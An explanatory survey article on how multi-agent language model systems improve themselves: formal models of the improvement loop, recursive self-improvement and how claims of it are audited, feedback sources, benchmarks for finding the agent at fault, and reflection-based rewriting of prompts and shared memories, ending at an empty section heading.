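# How multi-agent language model systems improve themselves

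## What a self-improving multi-agent system is and what it can change

A self-improving multi-agent system is a team of language model agents that uses the record of its past work to change how it works next time. The change can be one new sentence in one agent's instructions, a different route for messages between agents, further training of the underlying model, or an entirely new team.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output and change only with further training. An agent is a language model with instructions, and often memory and tools, that acts in steps towards a goal. The prompt is the written instructions the model receives with each request, and the memory is a store of text outside the model that the agent can consult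 and extend. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, count a model as an agent only if it runs inside a program that lets it act, observe the result and continue, so a model that answers once is not an agent. According to Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, at each step the agent receives an observation, retrieves whatever is relevant from its memory, reasons about it, drafts a plan, picks an action, carries it out with a tool such as a code interpreter, and writes the outcome back to memory.

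### An example team

For example, a small team that writes software might have three agents, all running on the same language model. The planner reads a task and writes a plan. The coder turns the plan into a program. The tester writes a few tests, runs the program on them, and either approves it or returns it to the coder with a report. Each agent has its own prompt and its own memory file. The communication graph, which defines who may send messages to whom, has three links: planner to coder, coder to tester, and tester to coder, so the tester has no way to reach the planner.

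The team attempts 100 programming tasks. Each task has hidden tests that no agent sees, and a separate program runs them on the finished code. The team solves 60 tasks.

A run (also called a trajectory or rollout in papers) is one complete attempt at a task, with all messages and actions recorded. The team therefore has 100 runs to learn from, 40 of which failed. In one failed run, the task was to return the second-largest distinct value in a list. The planner proposed sorting the list from high to low and taking the second item, and the coder implemented that plan. The tester tried three lists, none of which contained a repeated value, and approved the program. The hidden tests included the list 5, 5, 3, for which the program returned 5 instead of 3.

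A human engineer who reviewed this run could correct the planner's habits, tell the tester to try repeated values, or let the tester send objections to the planner. In a self-improving team, software chooses and makes such a change. People still write that software, and they usually supply the tasks and the hidden tests too.

### The loop in symbols

Qi and colleagues write the team at generation k, that is, after k rounds of change, as a bundle of five parts:

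S(k) = ( A(k), E(k), C(k), G(k), Π(k) )

A is the set of agents, here the planner, the coder and the tester. E is their environment, which consists of the programming tasks and the machine that runs the code. C is the communication protocol, the rules for messages. It might require the tester to report each failure with the input, the expected output and the actual output. G is the communication graph with its three links. Π is the set of collaboration policies, such as a rule that the coder gets three attempts before the team gives up.

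The next generation is a function of the present team and its history:

S(k+1) = Γ( S(k), H(k) )

The history H contains the runs and any feedback on them, such as the result of the hidden tests or a diagnosis of which agent went wrong. Γ (gamma) is whatever process uses that history to change the team. Most research on these systems is about what Γ should be.

The aim is that the new team should do at least as well as the old one, on average, over a range of tasks:

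average of J( S(k+1), ξ ) ≥ average of J( S(k), ξ )

Here ξ (xi) is a task drawn from that range, and J is the score. J can weigh success against the resources used, so a team that solves 63 tasks instead of 60 but makes ten times as many calls to the model may score lower than before. The average is taken over the whole range of tasks, not just the 100 at hand, because a team could memorize those 100 answers without getting better at programming. The inequality expresses a goal, and the formula does not guarantee that Γ will reach it. For example, a lesson that would have rescued the run with the repeated 5 may slow the tester down on tasks where repeated values never occur.

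### Variation, selection and retention

Qi and colleagues compare different kinds of Γ using three steps borrowed from the psychologist Donald T. Campbell. Campbell argued in a 1960 article that creative thought, much like Darwinian evolution, produces variations blindly, selects the useful ones and retains them. In a passage quoted in *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theory, he described this process as fundamental to all genuine increases in knowledge.

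For the example team, variation means proposing a changed version, such as a tester whose prompt has an extra line about repeated values. Selection means deciding whether that version is better. The loop might run the new team on the tasks again and find that it now solves 64. Retention means storing the change where later runs will use it, in this case the prompt file. Each step can fail separately. If selection is poor, even a loop with good proposals fills the prompt with harmful advice. A loop that selects well but doesn't store its changes has to make the same discovery again on the next list with repeated values.

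Campbell's theory is still disputed as an account of human creativity. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, wrote that the dispute had gone unresolved for more than half a century, and suggested that both sides had failed to define "creativity" and "blindness". The dispute matters little here because Qi and colleagues use the three steps without requiring blindness. In many of the systems they cover, a language model reads the failure and proposes a change to address it, rather than making a random one. The steps still provide three questions to ask about any self-improving system: where proposed changes come from, how the system chooses between them, and where it keeps the ones it selects.

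### Three levels of change

The same survey sorts changes by the part of the system they affect. Other surveys organize the field differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), for example, organizes it by what changes, when it changes and how.

The agent level, which papers call "agentic", covers changes to one agent's prompt, memory or weights. The new line in the tester's prompt is such a change. A person can read and delete that line, but it cannot make the tester do anything the underlying model can't. Training the weights can extend the model's abilities, but it takes more resources. All three agents in this team run on one model, so further training meant for the coder also changes the planner and the tester, unless the coder first gets its own copy.

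A system-level (systemic) change alters how the agents work together and may leave the agents themselves unchanged. The loop can alter the links between agents, the team's membership, or a memory that all members share. In the example, it could add a link from the tester to the planner. Failures caused by a bad plan would then go back to the planner, and the coder would no longer have to patch a program whose basic idea was wrong.

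At the meta level, the whole team is one candidate design among many. A search program might compare the planner, coder and tester with a single agent, and with a team of two coders who work separately and a judge who picks the better program. It runs each design on a sample of tasks and records what worked. Some meta-level systems build an archive of tested designs in this way, while others train a model to produce a suitable design on request. Qi and colleagues consider both kinds meta-level because their design knowledge carries over from one task to another.

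The boundary between the system and meta levels is blurry. GPTSwarm searches over graphs of agents, while G-Designer generates a communication graph to suit each task. Both produce a graph, but the survey places GPTSwarm at the meta level and G-Designer at the system level. The labels are therefore a rough guide, and comparisons of published systems should be based on what each one changes.

Six mechanisms bring about the changes:

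- In reflection, a language model reads the record of a run and writes a lesson or a revised instruction.
- Textual feedback passes written criticism backwards from the result to each agent that contributed to it.
- A fixed-rule update computes the change by a set formula, such as a running average of how often a link has led to success.
- Fine-tuning trains a model's weights further so that it imitates selected examples, which for this team could be the 60 successful runs.
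- Reinforcement learning makes choices likelier when higher reward follows them.
- Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, varies them and retains those that score well.

Reflection, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search occur at all three levels among the 31 systems in the survey.

### Temporary and persistent changes

Suppose one of the 100 tasks involves a database. The team adds a second tester with instructions about databases, solves the task, and then removes it. The next task begins with the original three agents. Qi and colleagues count this as self-evolution and label it ephemeral.

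Others would not count it as self-improvement. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reserves the term self-improving for systems that turn experience into persistent updates of their own components. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that repairing a program does not improve the team, even if the team saves the repaired program, unless the repair also changes something that later runs use. On that view, adding the new line to the tester's prompt improves the team, but correcting the second-largest function improves only its answer. The stricter usage also fits the formula better, because if the team returns to its starting state after every task, S(k+1) on the next task is just the old team.

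A temporary rearrangement requires extra model calls on every task because the system has to work it out again, but a bad one harms only that task. A persistent change is worked out once and reused on all later tasks, so any mistakes in it carry over to them too. According to Chen and colleagues, a revised answer disappears when the episode ends, an adjustment of the weights during use lasts for a session, and changes to an agent's prompts, skills and memory can accumulate indefinitely.

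A multi-agent system can improve before release, which papers call offline, or while it serves users, which they call online. Offline, developers run the loop for many rounds, then freeze the best version and release it. They can inspect what they release, but the agents stop learning once that version is frozen. An online system can adapt to kinds of task that nobody foresaw, but an untested change may reach a user.

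Qi and colleagues complain that the large majority of systems at the system and meta levels either discard their changes after each task or make changes only before deployment. By their own tables, this is true of 14 of 20 systems. The other six retain changes they make during use. One of the six is Puppeteer, which trains a central controller to decide which agent acts next. The survey's tables list Puppeteer as persistent, but its discussion cites it among the systems that discard their structures. Both descriptions can be true, because the controller's training lasts while the sequence of agents it assembles for a task does not. A claim that a system retains what it learns therefore needs to specify which part it retains.

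### Getting better at improving

A team that goes from solving 60 tasks to solving 66 has become better at programming, but not necessarily at improving itself. Liu and colleagues use the word improver for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the formula above, the improver is Γ. It has no generation number because the team changes while the procedure that changes it stays as its designers left it. In recursive self-improvement, the improver can change too, so Liu and colleagues give it its own generation number.

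A fourth agent could read the failed runs and rewrite the prompts of the other three. An agent that designs or revises other agents or teams is called a meta-agent. As long as the meta-agent's own prompt stays fixed, the team is self-improving in the ordinary sense. But the loop could also revise the meta-agent's prompt, for example by requiring it to compare each failed run with a successful one before it proposes anything. If the revised meta-agent then writes the next round of changes, the system is recursive, because the improver itself has changed. A system that uses meta-level search is not recursive if the search procedure never changes, however radical the team designs it produces.

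*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the phrase more loosely, for the whole process in which AI speeds up AI research and so leads to better AI. It counts division of labour among many agents as one way this can happen.

Surveys disagree about what a system must do to count as self-improving, even in the narrow sense. On the five-level scale in *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, a system reaches the fourth level, "bounded recursive self-improvement", when it is allowed to rewrite its own improvement mechanism and can sustain progress within a limited domain. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review about robots, gives its top grade only when the improvement mechanism itself has been shown to get better. This second test is stricter and better for judging claims, because a meta-agent that can edit its own prompt can also make that prompt worse.

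Such a gain is hard to verify. Suppose the original meta-agent takes the team from solving 60 tasks to solving 66, and the revised one then takes it from 66 to 69. The second gain is smaller, but the remaining tasks are probably harder, so the revised meta-agent may still be better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proves that when the state of the team fully determines which improver acts on it, no amount of data from such runs can separate the improver's effect from that of the team's starting state. The direct remedy is a swap test, in which researchers make two copies of the team that solved 60 tasks, give one to the old meta-agent and the other to the new one, allow both the same budget, and compare the resulting teams.

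The audit found 90 papers on the preprint server arXiv, up to mid-October 2026, that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claim a better improver, and 23 of the 26 report some comparison that bears on the claim. Only four compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of them, and the fourth had mixed results.

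In one favourable case, Liu and colleagues report that the updated improver in a system named MetaRSI-v1 added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. Over five rounds, the updated improver added 26.2 points in total and the original added 20.7. These larger gains are evidence that the updated improver was better, but each round added less than the one before on both paths, which is evidence against runaway acceleration in that setting. A similar experiment with the research agent AIDE² was inconclusive, with scores of about 0.780 and 0.782 after three runs of 50 steps on each side.

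*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an editable improver in the most detail. It combines a task agent and a meta-agent in a single program and lets the meta-agent rewrite any part of it, including itself. On one task, predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, the median score on new papers rose from 0 to 0.710 over 100 rounds. It stayed at 0 when the original meta-agent was frozen. This contrast exaggerates the improvement, because the initial 0 came from answers in the wrong format and part of the gain came from learning the format. On a second task, designing reward functions for a simulated robot, the scores were 0.372 with an editable meta-agent and 0.213 with a frozen one.

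These comparisons show that letting the meta-agent change over a whole run helped. To test whether the later meta-agent was itself better, Zhang and colleagues moved evolved programs to a new field, grading olympiad mathematics, and froze their meta-agents. The evolved programs produced large gains within 50 rounds, while the original meta-agent produced none. This did not count as a swap test in the audit, because the task agent had moved along with the meta-agent. A version of the paper from November 2026, after the audit's cut-off, reports a further experiment and attributes nearly all of the benefit to the meta-agent. The underlying model, the range of tasks and the method of evaluation were all fixed, and Zhang and colleagues write that the results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

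Liu and colleagues also conclude that the field has evidence of better improvers in particular settings, but no proof that the gains hold everywhere or keep accelerating. They list recursive self-improvement in multi-agent systems as a direction for future work.

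## Getting feedback and finding the agent at fault

All six mechanisms need a signal that one run went better than another, and most also require identifying which agent to change. The programming team gets its signal from the hidden tests. Many tasks have no such tests, so the designer must rely on a model's evaluation instead.

### Four sources of feedback

A verifier is a check that doesn't depend on the agents' opinion, such as a compiler, a unit test or a known answer. A judge model is a separate language model that reads an answer or a whole run and scores or criticizes it. Peer criticism comes from other agents on the team, and in self-assessment an agent reviews its own work.

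| Feedback | Cost | Reliability | Where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Usually low per run, but someone has to write the tests or collect the answers | High for what it checks, none for what it leaves out | Code, mathematics with known answers, games |
| Judge model | At least one model call per run, more for scoring every step | Varies with the judge and the question | Almost any task, including reports and plans |
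| Peer criticism | Extra messages in every run | Best when the critic has information or tools that the author lacks | Any team of two or more |
| Self-assessment | One extra model call | Usually the lowest, because critic and author share the same blind spots | Any agent |

The tester in the example ran the program and still missed the repeated value. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in a team that wrote a chess program. The team checked that the code compiled, but not that the game followed the rules of chess.

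Cemri and colleagues also had a judge model label the kinds of failure in each run. Its labels agreed with those of human experts at a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, however, three judge models given the same final response and the same correct answer sometimes disagreed about why the team had failed.

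Judging every step can be cheap. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a single agent on household and shopping tasks and had another model answer yes or no to whether each step made progress. The answers cost under $20 per training run.

Peer criticism can remove correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting case in which one agent held the correct minority view but gave it up under pressure to agree. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence.

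Self-assessment did worst in a test on long runs. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the underlying model the full log of each of 26 failed runs on research questions and asked it to criticize and revise the final answer, but it corrected none of them.

### Why a team's score does not name an agent

In the run with the repeated 5, the hidden tests reported one failure for the whole team. The planner made the mistake in the first message of the run, but it became visible only after the tester had approved the program. A loop that attributed the failure to the coder, which wrote the faulty line, would change the coder's prompt, and the planner would make the same mistake again.

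In longer runs, more steps separate a mistake from the evidence of it. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that had to use a company's figures to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in the first quarter of 2024. At step 2, the web agent fetched a file with the wrong date. The coding agent hit an error running its code at step 6, and the evidence that the file was wrong appeared only at step 11. A small model that read the log blamed the coding agent rather than the web agent.

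### Dividing the score with the Shapley value

A designer can learn more from the score by also testing smaller versions of the team. Suppose the coder alone solves 40 of the 100 tasks, the planner and coder solve 48, the coder and tester solve 54, and all three solve 60. Any group without the coder solves none, because no agent writes a program.

Now let the agents join one at a time, and credit each with the tasks its arrival adds. The credit depends on the order of arrival. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation, averages it over all possible orders:

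φ(i) = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the number in group S, and v is the number of tasks a group solves. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before agent i. Three agents have six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Planner adds | Coder adds | Tester adds |
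|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, tester | 0 | 48 | 12 |
| Planner, tester, coder | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, tester | 8 | 40 | 12 |
| Coder, tester, planner | 6 | 40 | 14 |
| Tester, planner, coder | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, planner | 6 | 54 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3.3** | **50.3** | **6.3** |

The shares add up to the team's 60 tasks, apart from rounding. The designer can see from them that both helpers contribute on average, and that the tester contributes about twice as much as the planner. A helper with a share near zero would be a candidate for removal, especially if it made many model calls.

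The team would lose 6 tasks without the planner and 12 without the tester, more than their shares of 3.3 and 6.3, so the shares don't predict the effect of removing an agent. The shares are lower because they are averages that include the orders in which a helper joins before the coder and can add nothing. The coder's share is large because the other agents depend on it completely, which doesn't prove that it works well.

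The shares also don't show which agent to repair, because they divide up the 60 successes and a repair has to fix some of the 40 failures. One new line in the tester's prompt might fix ten of those, even though the tester's share is only 6.3. Computing the shares also takes much more work as the team grows, because every possible group of agents has to attempt the tasks. Three agents form seven groups and ten agents form 1,023, so larger teams need estimates from a sample of orders. Later sections cover using contribution scores to set links between agents and to share reward in training.

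### Common ways for teams to fail

To find out what goes wrong inside failed runs, Cemri and colleagues had six experts study seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They arrived at 14 types of failure in three categories:

- System design: an agent departs from the task or from its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history, or does not recognize when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents: the conversation restarts, or an agent fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores what another agent told it, or acts against its own reasoning.
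- Verification: the team stops too early, checks too little or nothing, or checks incorrectly.

The run with the repeated 5 fits two types. The planner overlooked the word "distinct" in the task, and the tester checked too little.

The list suits teams that share one workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep private information and act for different people. Lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps do not arise in the same form among these agents, and other failures occur only because the agents are separate.

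### How accurately a model can read the log

The way to find the error with the least computation is to give a language model the log of the failed run and ask it to name the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well this works. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the runs come from automatically generated teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. The tasks are questions that often require web research.

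For each run, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step at which correcting the agent's action would have turned the failure into a success. The model then read the log in one of three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Reading step by step located the error more precisely than reading everything at once, but it used several times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

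Part of the difficulty lay in the logs, which contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single agent with tools. It records the prompts, incoming messages and tool results, and it includes the software needed to run each case again. With this fuller record, a model that could look up individual steps reached these accuracies:

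| What the model received | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and the option to replay steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full record, but not the correct answer to the task | 59.1% | 26.1% |

The easiest way for a builder to improve fault-finding is to log every agent's input as well as its output. Early errors remained the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the model located 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues compared models that are now at least a year old, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so current ones may do better.

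Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found the label uncertain in 14 of them. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several separate attempts within one run, each with its own mistake. GPT-5 named the labelled step 53% of the time in the clear cases and 7% in the uncertain ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that low scores come mainly from the assumption that each failure has a single correct cause.

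Which agent is at fault also depends on how the decisive step is defined. Under the Who&When definition, the planner is at fault in the run with the repeated 5, because a correct plan would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant treats a mistake as recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching it, so under its definition the tester is at fault. Both answers point to a sensible repair, but after failures like this one, a loop that uses the first definition will keep changing the planner, while a loop that uses the second will keep changing the tester.

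A much larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, was also available by late 2026. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. In October 2026, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) called attribution on the benchmark's single-agent runs nearly saturated and tested only on 1,750 multi-agent runs. High accuracy on inserted errors may not carry over to natural failures, which often contain several mistakes. A method may also score well just by guessing where in a run the labelled errors tend to fall, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports accuracy as the gain over such a guess.

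### Training a tracer on inserted errors

Inserted errors also provide training data. Zhang and colleagues built AgenTracer to produce labelled failures without human annotators. It takes a successful run, corrupts the action at one step and lets the team continue from there. If the team then fails, the corrupted step is known to be the cause and can be labelled as such. In the example, the program could take a run in which the plan said to remove duplicates, delete that instruction, and have the coder and tester carry on.

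To label runs that have already failed, AgenTracer tests corrections one step at a time. A model given the correct answer proposes a small correction at the first step, and the team continues from the corrected action. If the team fails again, the model tries correcting the second step, and so on until the team succeeds. A long run may need dozens of replays before it has a label.

The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent frameworks. Zhang and colleagues used them to train a tracer, an 8-billion-weight model specialized in finding the error. The training rewarded it for identifying the right agent and gave partial credit for a step close to the right one. When given the correct answers, the tracer identified the exact step in 20.7% of the Magentic-One failures in Who&When and 42.9% of the failures from generated teams. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger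 general model, reached 17.2% and 40.7%. Without the correct answers, which is the usual situation in deployment, the tracer scored 37.3% on the generated teams, slightly below Claude Sonnet 4's 38.8%. The tracer's advantage in locating steps is small, but it is far cheaper to run.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

A diagnosis from the log alone is a guess, so DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, tests it by experiment. DoVer splits the log into separate attempts. For each one, a model names a suspected error and writes a correction to either the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator. DoVer then restores the team to its state just before the suspected error, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It repeats each test three times because the agents' output varies.

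In the example, the corrected plan would tell the coder to remove duplicates before sorting. If the new program passes the hidden tests in at least two of three replays, the diagnosis stands. If the coder follows the new plan and the program still fails without getting closer to a solution, the diagnosis was wrong. If the coder ignores the plan, the replay doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right.

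On the Who&When tasks, 58% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because an agent could not do what the correction asked. The corrections rescued 17.6% of the attempts on those tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49% on school mathematics problems. A fair comparison also needs replays with no correction, since a team may succeed on a second try by luck. The procedure requires software that can save and restore the state of every agent, and Ma and colleagues found that adding this took considerable work.

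### Whether better diagnosis gives better repair

Several experiments have used a diagnosis to make a repair, but they do not isolate the effect of a more accurate diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues gave the tracer's explanation of each failure to the team for its next attempt. After three rounds, performance had risen by 4.8% to 14.2%, depending on the team and task. Self-Refine and CRITIC, two older methods in which a model criticizes finished work, helped much less, and CRITIC lowered one team's score by 5.5%. The self-assessment that failed in the DoVer tests was a version of Self-Refine, and a version of CRITIC did no better there.

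These comparisons suggest that specific, well-placed feedback works better than general criticism. However, the methods differ in timing as well as accuracy, since DoVer intervenes in the middle of a run and the other two begin after the final answer. A direct test would keep the repair procedure fixed, give it either the agent actually at fault, the tracer's choice or a random agent, and compare the repaired teams on new tasks.

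Fan and colleagues came closer to a controlled test of step scores, although with one agent rather than a team. They trained the same model with the same reinforcement learning method, with and without the scores, and it succeeded on 90.0% of household tasks with them and 66.3% without. The judge was told whether each episode had succeeded, so its role was to divide that result among the steps.

Most of the team repairs were also temporary, because they corrected an answer without changing the team. Lasting repairs have mostly needed people. Cemri and colleagues redesigned existing teams to address the failures they had found, and success rose by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another with the same underlying model. Ma and colleagues read through their inconclusive cases and noticed that the web agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After they added both abilities,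 DoVer's corrections solved three previously unsolved tasks.

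## Rewriting prompts and memories by reflection

A language model can use reflection to make the kind of lasting repair that Cemri and colleagues made by hand. The repair changes the text of a prompt or a memory without changing the agents' weights.

One round of reflection has five steps:

1. Record: the software saves the run and the result of any check on it.
2. Diagnose: a model works out what went wrong or what went well. This model, the reflector, may be one of the agents or a separate one.
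3. Write: the reflector turns the diagnosis into a lesson for a memory or a new line in a prompt.
4. Decide: the loop keeps the change, discards it or tries it out first.
5. Retrieve: when a new task arrives, the software looks up the stored lessons that seem relevant and adds them to the agents' prompts. A line in a prompt needs no lookup, because the agent receives it every time.

*Reflexion* (2023) established this pattern for single agents. After a failed attempt, the agent's environment returns only a pass/fail result or a number. A model turns that result into a short note on what to do differently, which the agent reads before its next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success by 22 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The gains were 20% on questions that require combining several facts and up to 11% on Python problems. The agents were retrying tasks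 they had already failed, so these results show that a note can help on a later attempt at the same task, but not that it helps with new tasks.

### A useful lesson and a false one

Suppose that, in the run with the repeated 5, the reflector receives the log and the failed hidden test, in which the list 5, 5, 3 produced 5 instead of 3. It writes in the tester's memory: "When a task ranks or counts values, test a list with repeated values." Later, the team has to find the third-highest distinct score in a tournament. The software retrieves the lesson because both tasks rank numbers. The tester then includes tied scores, the program fails, and the coder corrects it before the tester approves it. The lesson carries over because it describes a kind of input, whereas "Return 3 for the list 5, 5, 3" would have helped with only one task.

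Another run leads to a false lesson. The task is to sort dates from oldest to newest. The coder uses a standard date library, which reads 03/04 as 4 March, but the dates in this task put the day first. The program fails, and this time the reflector's only feedback is that it failed. The reflector finds the library in the log and writes in the coder's memory: "Do not use the date library, because it sorts incorrectly." On the retry, the coder writes its own date comparison, which happens to read the day first, and passes. The success seems to confirm the lesson. From then on, the coder avoids the library, and the team fails tasks it used to solve because the coder's own code gets leap years wrong.

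If the reflector had been given the failing input, it would probably have found the real cause. The loop could also have run several date tasks with and without the lesson before storing it.

### Rewriting role descriptions

Lu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *MorphAgent*, apply reflection to the part of the prompt that describes an agent's role. Each agent has a profile, a text that sets out its skills, its current task and its rules for dealing with the others. The agents start with identical or nearly empty profiles and rewrite them for up to five rounds before they begin work. After each round, a program scores the profiles in three ways:

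- Role clarity combines the grammatical structure of the profile, the variety of its words and its references to relevant skills.
- Role differentiation measures how much the profiles differ from each other.
- Task-role alignment compares the profiles with the task description and checks whether the stated abilities match the task's difficulty.

For role differentiation, the program converts each profile p into a list of numbers, e(p), that represents its meaning. It then averages the differences over all pairs of agents:

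differentiation = h( average over pairs i, j of [ 1 − cos( e(p_i), e(p_j) ) ] )

The cosine is close to 1 when two profiles have similar meanings, and h rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The scores determine what feedback an agent receives. An agent whose profile resembles the others is told to highlight unique skills, and one whose scores have fallen is told to revisit its latest changes. In one software project, all the agents began by writing code, and by the fifth round they had divided the work into coordination, development and debugging.

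These scores rate the text of the profiles, and a better score is only loosely related to how well the team works. In the example team, a tester could raise its differentiation score by describing itself less like the coder and still never try a repeated value. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, a team running on GPT-4o-mini solved 52.00% of tasks with all three scores, 50.67% with none, and only 41.66% with role differentiation alone. The three scores together helped more on the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, raising the share of tasks solved from 38.33% to 43.33%.

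Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective Multi-Agent Collaboration based on Large Language Models*, judge reflections by their effect on the team's results instead. Their system, COPPER, trains a single reflector that adjusts the prompts of all the agents. In training, each reflection gets a counterfactual reward, which estimates how much it contributed. Suppose the planner, coder and tester each receive a reflection, and the team then solves 66 tasks. If only the tester's reflection is removed, the team solves 62, so that reflection gets a reward of 4. If all three reflections shared the team's score, a useless one would get the same reward as a good one.

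Reinforcement learning then makes the reflector more likely to write reflections like those that received high credit. The agents' weights do not change. Bo and colleagues tested COPPER on multi-step questions, mathematics and chess, and found that the trained reflector also worked with agents running on other models.

### Memories built through competition

An agent can also collect lessons by competing with other agents. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentCourt*, simulated civil trials in which two lawyer agents argue before a judge agent. After the verdict, the lawyers update three stores:

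- The regulations store holds laws that came up in the trial and others that might have applied.
- The experience store holds lessons from the lawyer's own conduct and from the opponent's arguments.
- The case library holds a structured record of each trial, with its background, its type, three to five keywords, quick points of reply and possible lines of argument.

The lawyer agents went through 1,000 cases in seven days, using complaints and defence statements from real Chinese courts. They then scored 12.1% higher than the original agents on CourtBench, a set of 124 multiple-choice questions about how to respond in a hearing.

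Most of the feedback in this system comes from one model, GPT-4o-mini, which ran the lawyers and the judge, drafted the CourtBench questions, and graded the test debates. The human checks are therefore important. Senior lawyers corrected the questions, and legal professionals who assessed 40 cases also found that the agents had improved.

*Richelieu* (2024) applies the same idea to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and then move simultaneously. The agent plays against itself, reflects on those games and consults its memory of them when it plays again. In games without negotiation it scored well ahead of other agents, although some of them had learned from human games and Richelieu had not. It also beat an agent built with AutoGPT, a general agent program. Self-play has an advantage over a simulated court because the rules of the game determine the winner, so the feedback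 is independent even when every player runs on the same model.

### Memories shared by the whole team

The log of a team's run can be up to ten times as long as a single agent's, so the software cannot simply paste old logs into new prompts. *G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) organizes the logs as three connected graphs. The bottom graph records which message led to which. The middle graph has a point for each past task, marked as solved or failed and linked to related tasks. The top graph contains general lessons, each linked to the tasks that support it.

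When a new task arrives, G-Memory finds the one or two most similar past tasks and their direct neighbours. It then collects the lessons these tasks support from the layer above and their messages from the layer below. A model cuts each conversation to its essential part and selects what suits each agent's role. After the run, G-Memory adds the new task to all three layers. In one household example, the task was to put a clean cloth on a countertop. G-Memory retrieved an earlier task of putting a clean egg in a microwave, in which one agent had stopped another from putting the egg in before washing it.

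Zhang and colleagues compared G-Memory with six other memory designs in three existing multi-agent frameworks. These are the average scores over five benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, including the rival designs with the lowest and highest averages:

| Framework | No memory | ChatDev's memory | Voyager's memory | G-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 48.3 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| DyLAN | 43.1 | 38.2 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
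| MacNet | 42.0 | 41.5 | 47.1 | 52.0 |

ChatDev's memory lowered the average in all three frameworks. It stores only the results of past tasks, which are little help in carrying out a new one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested general lessons and old conversations separately. In AutoGen, conversations alone worked better than lessons alone on a planning game (54.46 against 50.00), while lessons alone worked better on fact-checking (68.77 against 63.27). Combining the two worked best on both tasks. The researchers conclude that conversations matter slightly more, but their own averages are slightly higher for lessons.

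A shared memory can also be much simpler. *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes LIET, a system in which agents do household chores together and keep one list of tips on what to tell each other. When Alice sends Bob a message, Bob reflects on whether it helped him plan. He also sees Alice's plan, which shows him what she could have said. He then rewrites the list, and both agents use the new version for their next messages. The receiver is well placed to judge a message because he knows what information he lacked.

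With GPT-4o, two LIET agents finished their chores in an average of 40.3 steps, compared with 48.4 for CoELA, an earlier system without such a list. LIET took 49.3 steps when the agents stopped updating the list, and 52.7 when they kept the list but did not have a separate fine-tuned model that estimates how long each action takes. LIET therefore beat CoELA only with both parts. The test had 10 episodes, so the exact differences are uncertain.

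### Reflecting as a team

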